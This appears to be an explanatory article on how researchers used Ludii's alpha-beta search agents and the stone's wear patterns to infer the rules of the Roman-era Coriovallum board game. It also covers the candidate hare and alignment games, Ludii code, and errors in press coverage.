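# Inferring the rules of the Coriovallum stone game from AI self-play and wear patterns

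## The Coriovallum stone, its wear and the question the study asked

The Coriovallum stone is an oval block of limestone, small enough to carry, with a pattern of straight lines cut into its upper face. It comes from Heerlen, a city in the south-east of the Netherlands built on the remains of the Roman town of Coriovallum, and is now object 04433 in the city's Het Romeins Museum. The lines look like a game board, but historians of games know of no other board with this pattern and no Roman text describing a game that would fit it. In *Ludus Coriovalli*, published in the archaeology journal *Antiquity*, Crist, Piette and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the rules by simulation. They had two computer agents play many candidate games on the pattern, counted how often pieces moved along each line, and looked for games in which pieces moved most often along the lines with the most wear beside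 them. Nine combinations of rules and board met their criteria, and in all nine a player wins by trapping the opponent's pieces.

Archaeologists usually identify a game board by matching its pattern to games that ancient writers mention or artists depict. This fails for a board with a unique pattern. Such boards may be fairly common, because people drew many games on the ground, played them with pebbles or seeds, and only occasionally carved one into stone. Wear offers other evidence of how a game was played, because where it forms depends on how players moved the pieces.

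### The object

The block measures 212 × 145 × 71 mm and weighs 3.38 kg. It is white Jurassic limestone from the quarries at Norroy in north-eastern France, which builders in Rome's northern provinces used as a substitute for marble because it was pale, smooth and soft enough to carve. They mostly used it for large pieces such as pillars and funerary monuments, so a piece this small is unusual. It is roughly the size of a brick, but the builders of Coriovallum made their bricks from a coarser limestone quarried less than 5 km away. Someone worked the block on every side, bevelled its edge and made the top smoother than the rest. Crist and colleagues infer that the maker shaped it to display the lines.

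Leiden University's *Researchers crack the rules of unknown board game from the Roman period* describes the pattern as a rectangle containing four diagonal lines and one straight line. The carver was not very careful. Some lines extend past the rectangle, and it is hard to tell whether the lines near the middle should meet at one point or three. The study therefore considered six readings of the pattern.

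The stone's date is inferred from the town's history. From about AD 250 the inhabitants turned part of the town centre into a fortified settlement, recutting much older architectural stone in the process. Crist and colleagues think the block is probably one of these reused pieces, reshaped and incised sometime before the western Roman empire fell in AD 476.

Little is known about how the stone was found. The museum's archives record little more than that it came from Heerlen. Leiden University dates the find to the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. DutchNews' *Stone is Roman gameboard and AI has worked out the rules* (2026) reports that it was found near the Roman baths at the end of the nineteenth century, together with numerous small tokens of stone, glass and bone. If that is right, the tokens would be good evidence that the stone was used for a game. But Smithsonian magazine's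 *This Ancient Roman Game Board Was a Mystery* notes that the pieces in the museum's photograph were not found with the stone, and Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery* gives the archaeological context as unknown.

Some press reports, among them New Atlas' *Ancient Roman board game stumped experts for decades*, have the slab excavated in 1984. In the *Antiquity* article that year appears only as the publication date of a book by A. Rieche on Roman children's and social games, which interpreted the stone as a game board. Probably somebody took the citation for a find date. (The catalogue number is not quite stable either: the record of the study's published data, Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024), in *Ludus Coriovalli AI-Simulated Play*, has 04422 for the same object.)

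There is no soil layer to date the stone by, and no room or burial to suggest who used it, so researchers have only the block itself to study. Walter Crist, an archaeologist at Leiden who specialises in ancient games, came across it in the museum in 2020. The museum had labelled it a game, but he was unsure about the label until he noticed marks of wear that were visible from a certain angle. According to an older notice from Maastricht University, *Is this stone in the Thermenmuseum Heerlen the oldest board game*, the computer scientist Cameron Browne, later a co-author of the article, had a different theory of what the stone was.

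### Where the stone is worn

Use-wear is damage that repeated contact with another object leaves on a surface. Archaeologists have long used it to tell what people did with grinding stones and flint tools. Scholars had suggested studying it on game boards, but nobody had done so systematically, so Crist and colleagues had no established description of what a much-played limestone board looks like.

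The most obvious trace, visible to the naked eye, is a distinctly smoother zone along one of the diagonals, at the bottom right in the article's pictures. The zone's inner boundary, towards the middle of the board, runs parallel to the diagonal at a distance of 16 to 18 mm. No boundary is apparent towards the rim.

To detect fainter traces of wear, Luk van Goor of the Heerlen restoration studio Restaura built a 3D model using photogrammetry and photometric stereo. Photogrammetry reconstructs a shape from overlapping photographs, and photometric stereo recovers fine relief from pictures taken under differently placed lights. The model's depth map shows that the upper surface is generally lower around the lines than away from them, including in places where no wear is visible to the naked eye.

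Under the microscope, the rock grains are level in the smooth diagonal zone and less so in the zones revealed by the depth map. They have no scratches or polish. The rest of the top is uneven with rounded grains, much like the underside. Crist and colleagues compared the slab with a freshly broken piece of Norroy limestone, in which the grains are hard to make out, and with a Roman inscription in the same stone. The inscription's two fragments were found in 1940 on the site of the baths, where, according to *Appendix XIX Schorn Minis* (2024), earlier builders had reused them. Its dressed face has the same rounded, uneven grain as the unworn parts of the slab, which suggests that carving and long burial do not by themselves level the grains. The levelling is consistent with rubbing by something harder than limestone.

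The centre line shows very little wear. Traces of use near the corner laterally opposite the smooth diagonal are visible only under a microscope.

The simulated games had to reproduce heavy wear along one diagonal, lighter wear along the lines in general, little wear on the centre line, and some wear near the opposite corner. A simulation yields an exact count for every line, whereas the stone gives something closer to a ranking of regions. Even that ranking is incomplete, because the sides of the rectangle next to the worn diagonal lie so close to it that nobody can tell the wear on those three lines apart.

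### Worn surface or deeper lines?

News reports may have given readers a different picture of the stone. CP24's *AI cracks Roman-era board game* (2026) explained that 3D imaging had found some lines to be deeper than others, which suggested that pieces had moved along them more often. DutchNews gave much the same account, and Scientific American's *Rules of mysterious ancient Roman board game decoded by AI* described gameplay that would replicate the grooves. The wording comes from a Maastricht University press statement, *Thanks to AI, we can play a Roman game again*, which quotes van Goor as saying that some lines are a fraction of a millimetre deeper and that players used those more.

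The article instead reports abrasion of the surface *beside* the lines. The confusion may be only a matter of translation. The Dutch version of van Goor's remark, printed in the popular science magazine KIJK's *AI ontdekt dat Romeinse steen uit Heerlen een strategisch bordspel is*, uses the word *sporen*, "traces". Leiden University's English text also uses "traces", and only the Maastricht version uses "lines".

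Deep grooves and wear beside the grooves suggest different causes. A groove's depth depends mainly on how hard the carver pressed. A flat counter wider than the groove slides over it without touching the bottom and, if anything, makes it shallower by grinding down the stone on either side. A deep line would therefore be poor evidence of frequent moves. Sliding should leave something like a smooth, lowered strip next to the line.

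### Sliding counters and the 20 mm band

Crist and colleagues argue that players would have pushed their pieces along the lines. Roman counters from sites such as Coriovallum are typically low discs or domes of glass or stone. Players tend to pick up a tall piece like a chess pawn, but a flat one is easier to push. This argument from convenience is reasonable, although nobody recorded how people handled counters on this board. Hard glass or stone dragged repeatedly over soft limestone will wear the limestone down.

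The largest Roman-era piece found at Coriovallum is 20 mm across, so Crist and colleagues expected wear only within 20 mm of a line if the pieces kept to the lines. The smooth zone fits this prediction because it ends 16 to 18 mm from the lines.

It passes a lenient test, though. A counter 20 mm wide with its centre on the line reaches only 10 mm to either side, so it must run 6 to 8 mm off centre to smooth stone 16 to 18 mm away. If play caused the wear, players must have pushed their pieces rather loosely or used bigger ones than any that survive from the town. Loose pushing is plausible in a casual game on a roughly drawn board. But a band of 20 mm on both sides of every line covers a large share of a face only 145 mm across, so wear from some other cause had a fair chance of falling inside it. The shape of the smooth zone, which follows the diagonal, is better evidence of play.

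### Two kinds of game

To simulate play, the study needed rules to try. Its search of documented European games on small boards turned up essentially two kinds.

In a **blocking game**, a player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move. Most of the study's candidates are modelled on haretavl, a Scandinavian game in which several "dogs" try to trap one or more "hares". KIJK's rules for the game that came out of the study are a simple example. One player, the hunter, has four pieces and the other, the prey, has two. On each turn a player moves one piece to an adjacent intersection. Once the hunter has trapped the prey, the players swap roles, and whoever needed fewer moves as hunter wins.

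In an **alignment game**, players try to get a set number of pieces in a row. In the versions relevant here, two players take turns placing three pieces each on the board, then move them around until one player has three in a row. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is an alignment game, although Scientific American gives it as an example of a blocking game.

Europeans have played alignment games since Roman times at the latest, but the earliest firm evidence of blocking games in Europe is medieval. A Roman blocking game would therefore be several centuries older than any known so far.

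A *playing site* is a point where a piece can stand, and an *edge* is the line between two neighbouring sites, along which a piece can slide. A *board* is one reading of the incised lines as a network of sites and edges. A *ruleset* is a complete set of rules, including the number of pieces, their starting positions and how the game ends. A *configuration* is one ruleset on one board, and a *playout* is one complete simulated game.

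### Ludii

The simulations ran on Ludii, a program that can play any game whose rules are written in its language. It came out of the Digital Ludeme Project, which Browne led at Maastricht University with European Research Council funding. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) write in *Ludii* that the project began in 2018 as a five-year effort to put the 1,000 most influential traditional games into one playable database. Ludii grew from an earlier program, Ludi, which *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes as based on similar principles. The project has since ended, but Sacré (2026) reports in *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* that most research on general game-playing programs now uses Ludii.

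A *ludeme* is a unit of game-related information, such as "a square board three cells wide" or "a line of three wins", and in Ludii a game is a structure of such units. The complete description of noughts and crosses takes 24 symbols and words in Ludii, compared with 381 in the older standard language for such programs. Changing the board can require altering only one parameter, which makes it easy to try the same rules on several readings of one stone. Ludii stores a board as a network of sites and connections, works out the legal moves in any position, and keeps a full record of each playout. The counts of movement along each edge come from these records.

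The article describes how the researchers took rules from the Ludii database, recombined them, and had agents play the resulting games by looking ahead through the possible moves. Maastricht University's statement describes the team as "training" Ludii on about a hundred old games, after which the program produced its own rules. That wording suggests a learning system, which is not what the article describes.

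### The question

Finding rules that work on a given pattern is not hard. Dennis Soemers, a computer scientist on the team, told Maastricht University that Ludii will always find some for a pattern like this one. People can do it too. In *Foundations of Digital Archæoludology*, the report of a meeting that set out the aims of the field, Browne, Soemers and colleagues (2019) describe how the game designer Fred Horn received a picture of some graffiti, chose to treat it as a board and designed rules for it. They concluded that a good set of rules does not show that anyone ever played on the object. They hoped for a range of plausible rulesets that experts could judge, and said they were not seeking a single "correct" one.

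The Coriovallum study uses the wear on the stone to narrow down the possible rules. In Antiquity's press release, *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), Crist asks, roughly, whether simulated play can find rules, similar to those of other small European games, that reproduce the uneven damage on the stone. If it can, he takes this as confirmation that the object was probably a game board. The same comparison therefore has to support two conclusions, that people played on the stone and that they played a certain kind of game.

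The procedure ran as follows.

1. Crist and colleagues examined the stone by eye, with the 3D model and under the microscope, and noted which lines had wear beside them.
2. They turned the incised lines into six possible boards.
3. They took rules from documented European blocking and alignment games and combined them into rulesets, which gave 130 configurations.
4. Two agents using alpha-beta search, a method that looks ahead and skips moves that cannot affect the choice, played each configuration 1,000 times, with one second of thinking time per move.
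5. The researchers counted how often pieces moved along each edge, after reflecting or rotating the records of symmetrical games so that similar playouts lined up.
6. They discarded the configurations in which no diagonal stood out, compared the rest with the stone one by one, and kept the nine that fitted.

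## Choosing candidate boards and rules

The agents could only play games that Crist and colleagues had specified. To list the candidate games, the researchers first had to decide what the carver had meant to draw.

### Six readings of the lines

The six boards differ in whether the centre has one playing site or three, and in how the lines that extend past the rectangle are interpreted. The ends of those lines may be playing sites or slips of the carver's tool. When setting starting positions, the study mostly groups boards 1 and 2 together, as well as 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. That would fit three ways of interpreting the outer lines, each with a one-site and a three-site centre. Board 6 appears to be the simplest, with nothing outside the rectangle and one site in the centre.

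These details matter because a piece in a blocking game is stuck only when every neighbouring site is occupied, so dogs can trap a lone hare only on a site with no more neighbours than there are dogs. A corner where two sides and a diagonal meet has three neighbours, so it takes three dogs to trap a hare there. The loose end of an overrunning line may have just one neighbour, in which case one dog is enough. If all four diagonals meet at one central site, that site has at least four neighbours, so three dogs can never trap a hare on it. Splitting the centre into three sites probably leaves each with fewer neighbours. It also makes room for more pieces in the middle and adds short edges that a piece has to cross to get from one side to the other.

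Crist and colleagues lean towards a single central site because a counter large enough to have caused the wear would cover all three points at once, and the players would argue about which one it was on. They also note that other ancient boards have stray lines that look like mistakes. However, the outermost points are usable. They are very close to the rim, but Roman counters placed on them still rest on the stone. None of this was enough to rule out a board, so all six remained candidates.

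### Searching for small European games

The rules came from the database behind Ludii. Crist, Stephenson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ludii Games Database*, count 1,058 board games with enough surviving information to be useful. Crist, Stephenson and Browne's *Ludii Games Database* (2022) covers the period from 3500 BCE to the present. The database links each game's rules to evidence, such as an ancient text, an archaeological find or an ethnographer's notes.

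Ludii also computes "concepts" for each game, which are searchable properties such as the use of dice or the number of columns on the board. Ludii's *Concept Search* lists 809 of them. Crist and colleagues searched for games with a Num Playable Sites value of 20 or less and kept only those documented in Europe. The relevant results were the blocking and alignment games.

They then made an exception for blocking games, which are rare in the European record, and added ones played on larger boards. Ludii's *Evidence for Haretavl (Horsens)* describes one such board, a cross-shaped Danish one with 29 points. The game's rules are incomplete, but the game historian Peter Michaelsen thinks the hare probably started in the centre and four dogs at the end of one arm.

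The researchers understandably made an exception to the limit on points for hare games, since the rules of these games carry over easily from one board to another. They made no such exception for games in which players try to make rows of three, such as nine men's morris, whose 24 points exceed the limit.

### How to play the source games

Haretavl is more a family of local games than a single game. Ludii's *Evidence for Hund efter Hare (Vendsyssel)* describes a version that goes back to a man born in northern Denmark in 1898. Its board is a row of three diamonds joined by lines. One player has three dogs and the other has one hare. The dogs start on the outer, top and bottom corners of the diamond at one end, and the hare starts in the middle of the same diamond, so its only way out is towards the rest of the board. The hare moves first, and the players then take turns moving one piece along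 a line to an empty neighbouring point until the hare is stuck at one end of the board.

An older version, from the island of Funen around 1860, starts with an empty board. According to the Danish text in Ludii's *Evidence for Hyvn ætter Hare*, one player puts the hare on any crossing. The other player then adds the dogs one at a time, and the hare moves after each one. Once the dogs have trapped the hare, the players swap roles. The board is only a square divided into eight triangles, with a circle around it.

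The rules above include a winning condition for the dogs but none for the hare. One solution comes from gioco dell'orso, the "bear game" of Piedmont in north-western Italy, in which three hunters chase a bear. The players swap roles between rounds, and whoever survives longer as the bear wins. Mats Winther, who has programmed several of these games, reports in *Bear games* that the hunters can always win with good play and that neither side captures. He suggests that the bear should win if it survives a set number of moves, say forty.

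*Hare games*, by Winther, describes some other hare games in which the dogs may not move backwards and the hare wins by getting past them. This rule would greatly change the wear, because dogs that can only advance cross each edge in one direction and soon run out of moves. Crist and colleagues write that they varied the legal moves, but they describe changes only to the pieces, their starting places and the order of play, and do not mention a ban on moving backwards.

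Sources disagree about the Estonian game jänes soppi. Crist and colleagues describe it as a game in which both players have the same number of pieces and try to block each other. But Ludii's *Evidence for Jänes Soppi* describes three dogs against one hare, much as in Denmark. The players cut four small pieces from a stick, sharpen three to give the dogs pointed teeth, and notch the fourth to give the hare its split lip. The pieces may start in any arrangement, and the dogs have to trap the hare in a corner. The Estonian text is headed "variant 1", so the game with equal sides may be another variant.

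Three men's morris is a typical alignment game. In the University of Fribourg's rules, once all six counters are on the board, players must each turn slide one of their own along a line to an empty neighbouring point, without jumping over another counter. The usual board has eight possible rows of three. On the Coriovallum stone, the number would depend on how one reads the lines, because extra points in the middle of the rectangle or outside it can create new rows.

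### From a few games to 130 configurations

Of the 130 configurations, 112 are variations on haretavl. The standard game has three dogs and one hare, but Crist and colleagues also tried two against one, three against two and four against two, where the size and symmetry of the board made this sensible. By default the board starts empty. In other versions the pieces start on it in a symmetrical arrangement, and the article illustrates 18 arrangements for haretavl, some suited to all six boards and some to only one or two. In "switch" rulesets, the other player moves first. Having to move first can be a disadvantage on a board with few free sites.

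Adding a second hare changes the game considerably. If one hare is stuck, its owner can still move the other, so the dogs have to trap both at once. A hare on a neighbouring site can also block the other's exit, just as a dog would. None of the Danish, Italian or Estonian rules described above has two hares, so the four-against-two game looks like a recombination by the researchers. Maastricht University's *Play like a Roman* (2026), a rule sheet for the public, uses this version, with the hunter moving first. It also has players swap roles, which, unlike the second hare, has precedent in the rules from Funen and Piedmont.

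The figure of 130 almost certainly counts combinations of board and ruleset, so it already includes the six boards. The 18 configurations other than haretavl would then be exactly three rulesets played on each of six boards. The 112 haretavl configurations do not divide evenly by six, as expected if some starting positions fit only some of the boards. Crist and colleagues ran 1,000 playouts for each combination, so the whole experiment came to 130,000 playouts. If each of 130 rulesets had been played on every board, the total would have been 780,000.

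Each board therefore had about 22 candidates on average, and there may be only a few dozen distinct rulesets. The press reports don't match this. Semafor's *Researchers use AI to decode ancient Roman board game* (2026) describes the agents playing 100 different ancient and modern rulesets, and Popular Science's *Mystery stone is actually ancient Roman board game* describes a program analysing around 100 known Roman board games. Probably somebody rounded 130 down and called the configurations rulesets, and somebody else then mistook the rulesets for games. The Popular Science version cannot be right in any case, because the rules in the study come from games that people wrote down in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, mainly in Scandinavia.

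Of the 130 configurations, 112 are haretavl games, so at least 86% of the list consists of blocking games and at most 14% of alignment games. This makes it less surprising that only blocking games matched the stone than it would be if the list were evenly split.

### A ruleset in Ludii's language

Do Guti, a blocking game with two pieces on each side, is a compact example of a game in Ludii's language. Like the study's candidates, it is played on a small network of lines, its pieces start off the board, and a player who cannot move loses, though it was not one of the candidates itself. The code below comes from Hugging Face's *ludii instruction answer*, a collection of game descriptions paired with Ludii code.

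| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `(game "Do Guti" (players 2)` | Names the game and sets the number of players. |
| `(equipment {(board (add (remove ("AlquerqueGraph" 3 3)` | Begins the list of equipment with a grid of nine points, three by three, joined by straight and diagonal lines. |
| `vertices:{1 3 5 7})` | Deletes the midpoints of the four sides. The corners and the centre remain, renumbered from 0 to 4. |
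| `edges:{{3 0} {0 1} {1 4}}) use:Vertex)` | Draws the left, bottom and right sides, leaving the top open. Pieces stand on the points, as they would on the Coriovallum stone. |
| `(hand Each)` | Gives each player a place to keep pieces off the board. |
| `(piece "Disc" Each "StepToEmpty")})` | Gives both players discs, which move along one edge to an empty site. |
| `(rules (start (place "Disc" "Hand" count:2))` | Starts each player with two discs in hand. |
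| `phases:{(phase "Placement" (play (move (from (handSite Mover)) (to (sites Empty))))` | In the first phase, the player whose turn it is puts a disc on any empty site. |
| `(nextPhase Mover ("HandEmpty" Mover) "Movement"))` | Sends a player with no discs left in hand on to the second phase. |
| `("PhaseMovePiece" "Movement")}` | In the second phase, players move one of their discs each turn. |
| `(end ("NoMoves" Loss))))` | Ends the game when a player has no legal move. That player loses. |

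The names in quotation marks, such as "StepToEmpty", are mostly shorthand for longer pieces of code that many games share.

This game is easy to play by hand. The four discs leave one of the five sites empty, and every move fills it. The board has no top side, so the top left corner connects only to the bottom left corner and the centre. If the top left corner is empty on your turn and your discs are on the two right-hand corners, you cannot move and you lose.

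Adding `{3 4}` to the list of edges draws in the missing side. Every corner then has three neighbours, so a disc can move to an empty corner from three of the other four sites. Each player has two discs, so at least one of them can always move. When the centre is empty, all four discs can move. Neither player can ever lose, and the game goes on forever. A single line on the board therefore determines whether these rules produce a game that can be won, which is a good reason for the study to have tried its rulesets on all six boards rather than just one.

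Do Guti would become a hare game if the players had different numbers of pieces and the last line made the dogs win when the hare cannot move. In the code that Hugging Face hosts for Bagha Guti, a hunt game with one tiger and 21 goats, the equivalent line is `(if (no Moves P1) (result P2 Win))`. The tiger's moves also include a `Hop` clause, which lets the tiger jump over a goat and remove it from the board. Without that clause, the tiger could move only by stepping to an empty point, like the hare.

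### What the list leaves out

None of the source games that Crist and colleagues name appears to involve capture. The limit on board size explains why most capture games are absent. Alquerque, a medieval game in which players jump over each other's pieces, is played on 25 points, according to Ludii's *Evidence for Alquerque*. Ludus latrunculorum, the best-known Roman strategy game, needs a grid of at least six by six squares.

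Cercar la liebre is a more awkward omission. Ludii's *Evidence for Cercar La Liebre* takes the game's rules from a book compiled for Alfonso X of Castile in the thirteenth century. Up to twelve pieces try to corner a rabbit, which can capture them by jumping over them and wins by reducing them to nine. It is a European blocking game, and its written rules are nearly six centuries older than the ones from Funen. The exception for blocking games on larger boards could have allowed its inclusion.

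The one good argument for leaving captures out is that they make wear harder to estimate. A player who jumps over a piece has to lift the counter across two edges without rubbing against either, so a count of moves along the edges would no longer be a simple stand-in for wear. This makes the method better suited to games without captures, but it isn't evidence that the people of Coriovallum played one.

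The candidate rules also leave out dice games, although the Romans played them. Popular Science mentions ludus duodecim scriptorum, a race game on a board like backgammon's. Players could have thrown dice to move counters around the lines on the stone, in which case the wear would depend largely on the route the pieces had to follow and much less on tactics.

The hardest gap to fill is the games that died out. Crist, Stephenson and colleagues point out that people learned most games from other players, and that written rules became important only in the industrial era. A search of documented rules cannot find a Roman game that no Roman author described and nobody played after the fifth century. The stone's pattern is unique, so its game may well be one of these lost games.

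One reason to start from documented games is that a list of invented games has no natural limit. Another is that people are known to have enjoyed playing by documented rules. Crist, Stephenson and colleagues write in their description of the database that games from similar times and places can indicate what is missing from an incomplete one. According to Ludii's release notes, its process for reconstructing games takes geographical distance into account.

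The Coriovallum list meets this standard for place but not for time. All the source games are European, but nearly 1,400 years separate the fall of the western empire from the game from Funen. Some evidence narrows the gap. Michaelsen (2009), in *Haretavl*, is certain that people played the game in Riga in the 1200s and thinks it was probably known around the Mediterranean in antiquity. Crist and colleagues, however, date the Latvian boards to the fourteenth century. Winther reports that the games historian Ulrich Schädler proposed a Roman origin for bear games, based on third-century diagrams from Augst in Switzerland. Winther tried the diagrams as bear boards and found that they work well.

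That is encouraging, but how well a game works is an uncertain guide to whether people played it. Winther also tried a hare board from medieval Riga and another from Funen, and could not get a decent game from either. He suspects that in some places hare games had become a ritual or a children's pastime, so it no longer mattered whether both sides had a chance of winning.

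## Playing the games with search agents

The AI in the study was a pair of alpha-beta search agents. Crist and colleagues had them play each configuration 1,000 times, with one second per move. Alpha-beta search is an old method, and computer scientists published a detailed analysis of it in 1975. The agents had no information about the wear on the stone and played only to win.

### How Ludii finds the legal moves

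To look ahead, a search agent needs a list of the legal moves in each position. *Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2021) explains that Ludii compiles a game's description into a "forward model", a set of functions for tasks such as listing the legal moves in a position, carrying out a move and copying the position. According to the *Ludii Game Logic Guide* (Piette, Browne and Soemers, 2021), the position is a compact record that holds numbers for each point on the board, identifying the piece there and its owner.

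In a blocking game without captures, listing the moves is easy. The program takes each piece belonging to the player whose turn it is, looks up the neighbouring points and keeps the empty ones. Here is an invented board with six points and seven edges:

```
A---B---C
|   |   |
D---E---F
```

Dogs on B and F are chasing a hare on A, and it is the dogs' turn. The dog on B can move to C or E, but not to A, where the hare is. The dog on F can also move to C or E, so the dogs have four legal moves. They win by trapping the hare, which two dogs can only do in a corner, since B and E have three neighbours each.

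An alpha-beta agent needs an exact list of legal moves for every position it searches beyond. A program that plays random games can do without the list, because it can pick a move and then check whether it is legal.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta search is a faster version of minimax, which assumes that both players choose the best move for their own side. It therefore rates a dog's move by the position after the hare's best reply.

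The agent needs a score to compare positions. Here the score can be the number of exits, meaning empty points next to the hare. The player with the dogs tries to lower the score, and the player with the hare tries to raise it.

| Dogs' move | Exits right after it | Hare's best reply | Exits after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| F–E | 1 | A–D (forced) | 1 |
| F–C | 1 | A–D (forced) | 2 |
| B–E | 2 | A–B | 2 |
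| B–C | 2 | A–B or A–D | 2 |

An agent that looks only one move ahead cannot choose between F–E and F–C. An agent that looks two moves ahead chooses F–E, because that move leaves the hare with one exit instead of two. With a third move of lookahead, it finds that after F–E the hare has to go to D, the dog on B moves to A, and the hare is stuck in the corner.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as minimax but scores fewer positions. Suppose the agent has searched F–E and found that it holds the hare to one exit. It then tries B–E and finds that the hare can reply A–B, which gives the hare two exits. B–E is already worse for the dogs than F–E, so the agent can skip the hare's other reply. It can skip a reply to B–C for the same reason. In this two-move search, minimax scores six final positions and alpha-beta scores four.

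Lecture slides from the University of Basel give the general rule. The search tracks alpha, the best result the maximising player (here the hare) can already guarantee, and beta, the best result the minimising player (the dogs) can already guarantee. When alpha is at least as high as beta, the agent can abandon that branch, because one of the players would never let the game reach it.

How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the agent starts with B–C, it has no earlier result to compare that move with and ends up scoring at least five positions. The saving can be much larger in longer searches. With four legal moves at every turn, a search ten moves deep has 1,048,576 final positions, but alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to score only 2,047 of them.

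### What an agent does with its second

It is impossible to predict how many moves ahead an agent can search in one second, so Ludii uses iterative deepening, which the *Ludii User Guide* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) describes in an appendix. The agent searches one move ahead, then starts again and searches two moves ahead, then three, until time runs out. Each search provides a good order for trying moves in the next one, which offsets some of the repeated work.

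If time runs out in the middle of a search, the agent plays the best move from the deepest search it has completed, as Soemers explains in *move selection in Alpha-Beta search* (2023), a thread that Tester001 started on Ludii's forum. Extra time can change the move only if it is enough to finish another level.

The agent also stops early when it has proved that it can win, and plays the winning move. This is the quickest win, because the agent tries short searches before long ones. When it has proved that it will lose, it plays the move that looked best in the previous, shallower search, where that move did not yet lose. Ludii's agents therefore win as quickly as they can and put off losing for as long as possible. This suits a game like gioco dell'orso, in which survival time decides the winner, but matters less in a game where the dogs only have to trap the hare eventually.

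When a search stops before the game is over, the agent has to estimate how good the position is. It does this with an evaluation function, usually a weighted sum of simple features. In the notation of *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, each feature of position *s* is a term fᵢ(s) with a weight cᵢ, so the whole function is

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + …

In chess, the number and value of a player's pieces usually matter most.

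Ludii has about a dozen such features. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 695 games with agents that looked two moves ahead. Agents using material, the number of pieces a player owns, won 62% of their games on average. Those using mobility, the number of legal moves, won 58%, and those using closeness to the corners won 57%. Agents that scored every position as zero won 49%. The paper suggests material, mobility and a variant of mobility as reasonable defaults for a new game about which nothing is known.

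Crist and colleagues do not say which evaluation their agents used. Soemers explains on Ludii's forum that alpha-beta agents use the features specified in the game's file. The user guide's description of the alpha-beta agent includes no default for games whose files specify no features. Newly assembled rulesets like the ones in this study could be among those games.

This is a serious gap. Material is the best feature on average, but it is useless here because, without captures, the number of pieces never changes. An agent using only material would rate all unfinished positions equally and move more or less at random until its search reached the end of the game. An agent whose evaluation favors mobility would move its pieces to well-connected points, and one whose evaluation favors corners would move them toward the corners. Any of these tendencies would affect the edge counts, and a reader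 could mistake that for an effect of the rules.

The games are small, which limits the problem. Four dogs and two hares can be arranged on a nine-point board in only 1,260 ways, or 2,520 counting whose turn it is. A computer can solve a game of that size completely. If the agents could usually search to the end of the game in one second, the evaluation would hardly have mattered. But Crist and colleagues don't report how deep the searches went, and a search can't reach the end of a game if a hare can escape indefinitely.

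### Search or training?

As the article describes them, the agents do not learn: they use nothing from earlier playouts, so their play does not improve from one game to the next.

The word "trained" in Maastricht University's press statement is therefore misleading. In machine learning, training means adjusting a program's internal numbers until it does better on examples. Leiden University's statement that the researchers "drew on" the rules of documented games is more accurate. Maastricht probably used "trained" loosely for a general audience.

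It may also have come from the team's other work, since Ludii does include some learning. Its developers have automatically tuned the evaluation weights for many of its built-in games. *Agents for fast game length estimates* (Barbero, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that Browne supervised, describes these weights as competent but not overly strong. Some of Ludii's built-in agents can also use patterns learned from self-play, but they belong to a different family from the alpha-beta agent. One of the computing grants that Crist and colleagues acknowledge was for evaluating "trained AIs". If their agents did use learned weights, the learning took place before the study and was about how to play well, not how to infer Roman rules from old ones.

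The press statement also says that Ludii identified variants that people would enjoy. The article does not test enjoyment. It makes the more modest claim that the most frequent type of match is a playable game.

### Why alpha-beta and not UCT

The main alternative was UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees. It is the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing sample games instead of checking every reply. Savary–Kerneïs (2026), in *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches*, a master's thesis that Piette supervised, divides the process into four steps:

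1. Selection: follow the most promising moves through the positions already in memory.
2. Expansion: add a new position to memory.
3. Simulation: play on from there to the end of the game, usually with random moves.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the averages for all the positions along the way.

The program repeats this until it runs out of time. In the selection step, UCT has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has barely tried. It picks the move with the highest value of

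average result + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of sample games from the current position and n is the number that began with that move. Suppose N is 100. A move with an average of 0.5 over 60 games scores about 0.89. A move with an average of only 0.2 over 10 games scores about 1.16, so UCT tries that one next.

Crist and colleagues chose alpha-beta because it tends to play better in small, simple games and is less prone to unrealistic blunders. The six-point board shows how sampling can go wrong. After F–E and A–D, the dogs have three legal moves and only B–A traps the hare, so a random sample game misses the win two times out of three. UCT would soon correct this on such a small board. In a more crowded position, though, it can overlook a single strong reply among many weak ones, while alpha-beta doesn't miss anything within the depth it has searched.

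Sampling has another drawback in blocking games. Ludii's standard UCT agent stops its random games after 200 moves. Dogs that move at random may take longer than that to trap two hares at once, so many of these games could end without a result and give the agent little information.

Programmers disagree about whether Monte Carlo or alpha-beta search is generally better. In *Choice of AI* (2020), a thread on Ludii's forum, ddyer0 reports that a simple Monte Carlo agent almost always crushes a simple alpha-beta agent. Another user has found the opposite in most games of movement and capture, and Soemers agrees, based on the team's own tests. Blocking games are games of movement, so this supports the choice of alpha-beta. But Crist and colleagues report no comparison of the two methods on their candidate games. They must at least have chosen alpha-beta deliberately, because Ludii's automatic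 setting defaults to UCT for unknown games, according to Barbero.

### How long the playouts took

The limit of one second per move seems to be more a convention than an estimate of how long a Roman would have thought. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) used the same limit to compare 61 agents in Ludii.

At one second per move, 1,000 games of, for illustration, 30 moves each would take 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours. Testing 130 configurations would then keep one processor busy for about 45 days. The agents use less than a second when they find a forced win. The playouts are independent of each other, so many processors can share the work, and Crist and colleagues had access to the Dutch national computing facilities.

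The time limit makes the results depend on the hardware. On a faster processor, an agent may finish another level of search in the same second and choose a different move.

### Ties, repeated positions and move limits

A few technical settings can change where the pieces go without changing the rules of the game.

When an agent rates several moves as equally good, its choice between them is partly random, because Ludii shuffles the legal moves before each new search. Without the shuffling, two agents that always reached the same depth would play exactly the same game 1,000 times. Nearly all the variety in the playouts must therefore come from ties. A thousand playouts are plenty to average out this randomness, but they can't correct a bias in the evaluation, which would affect every game in the same way.

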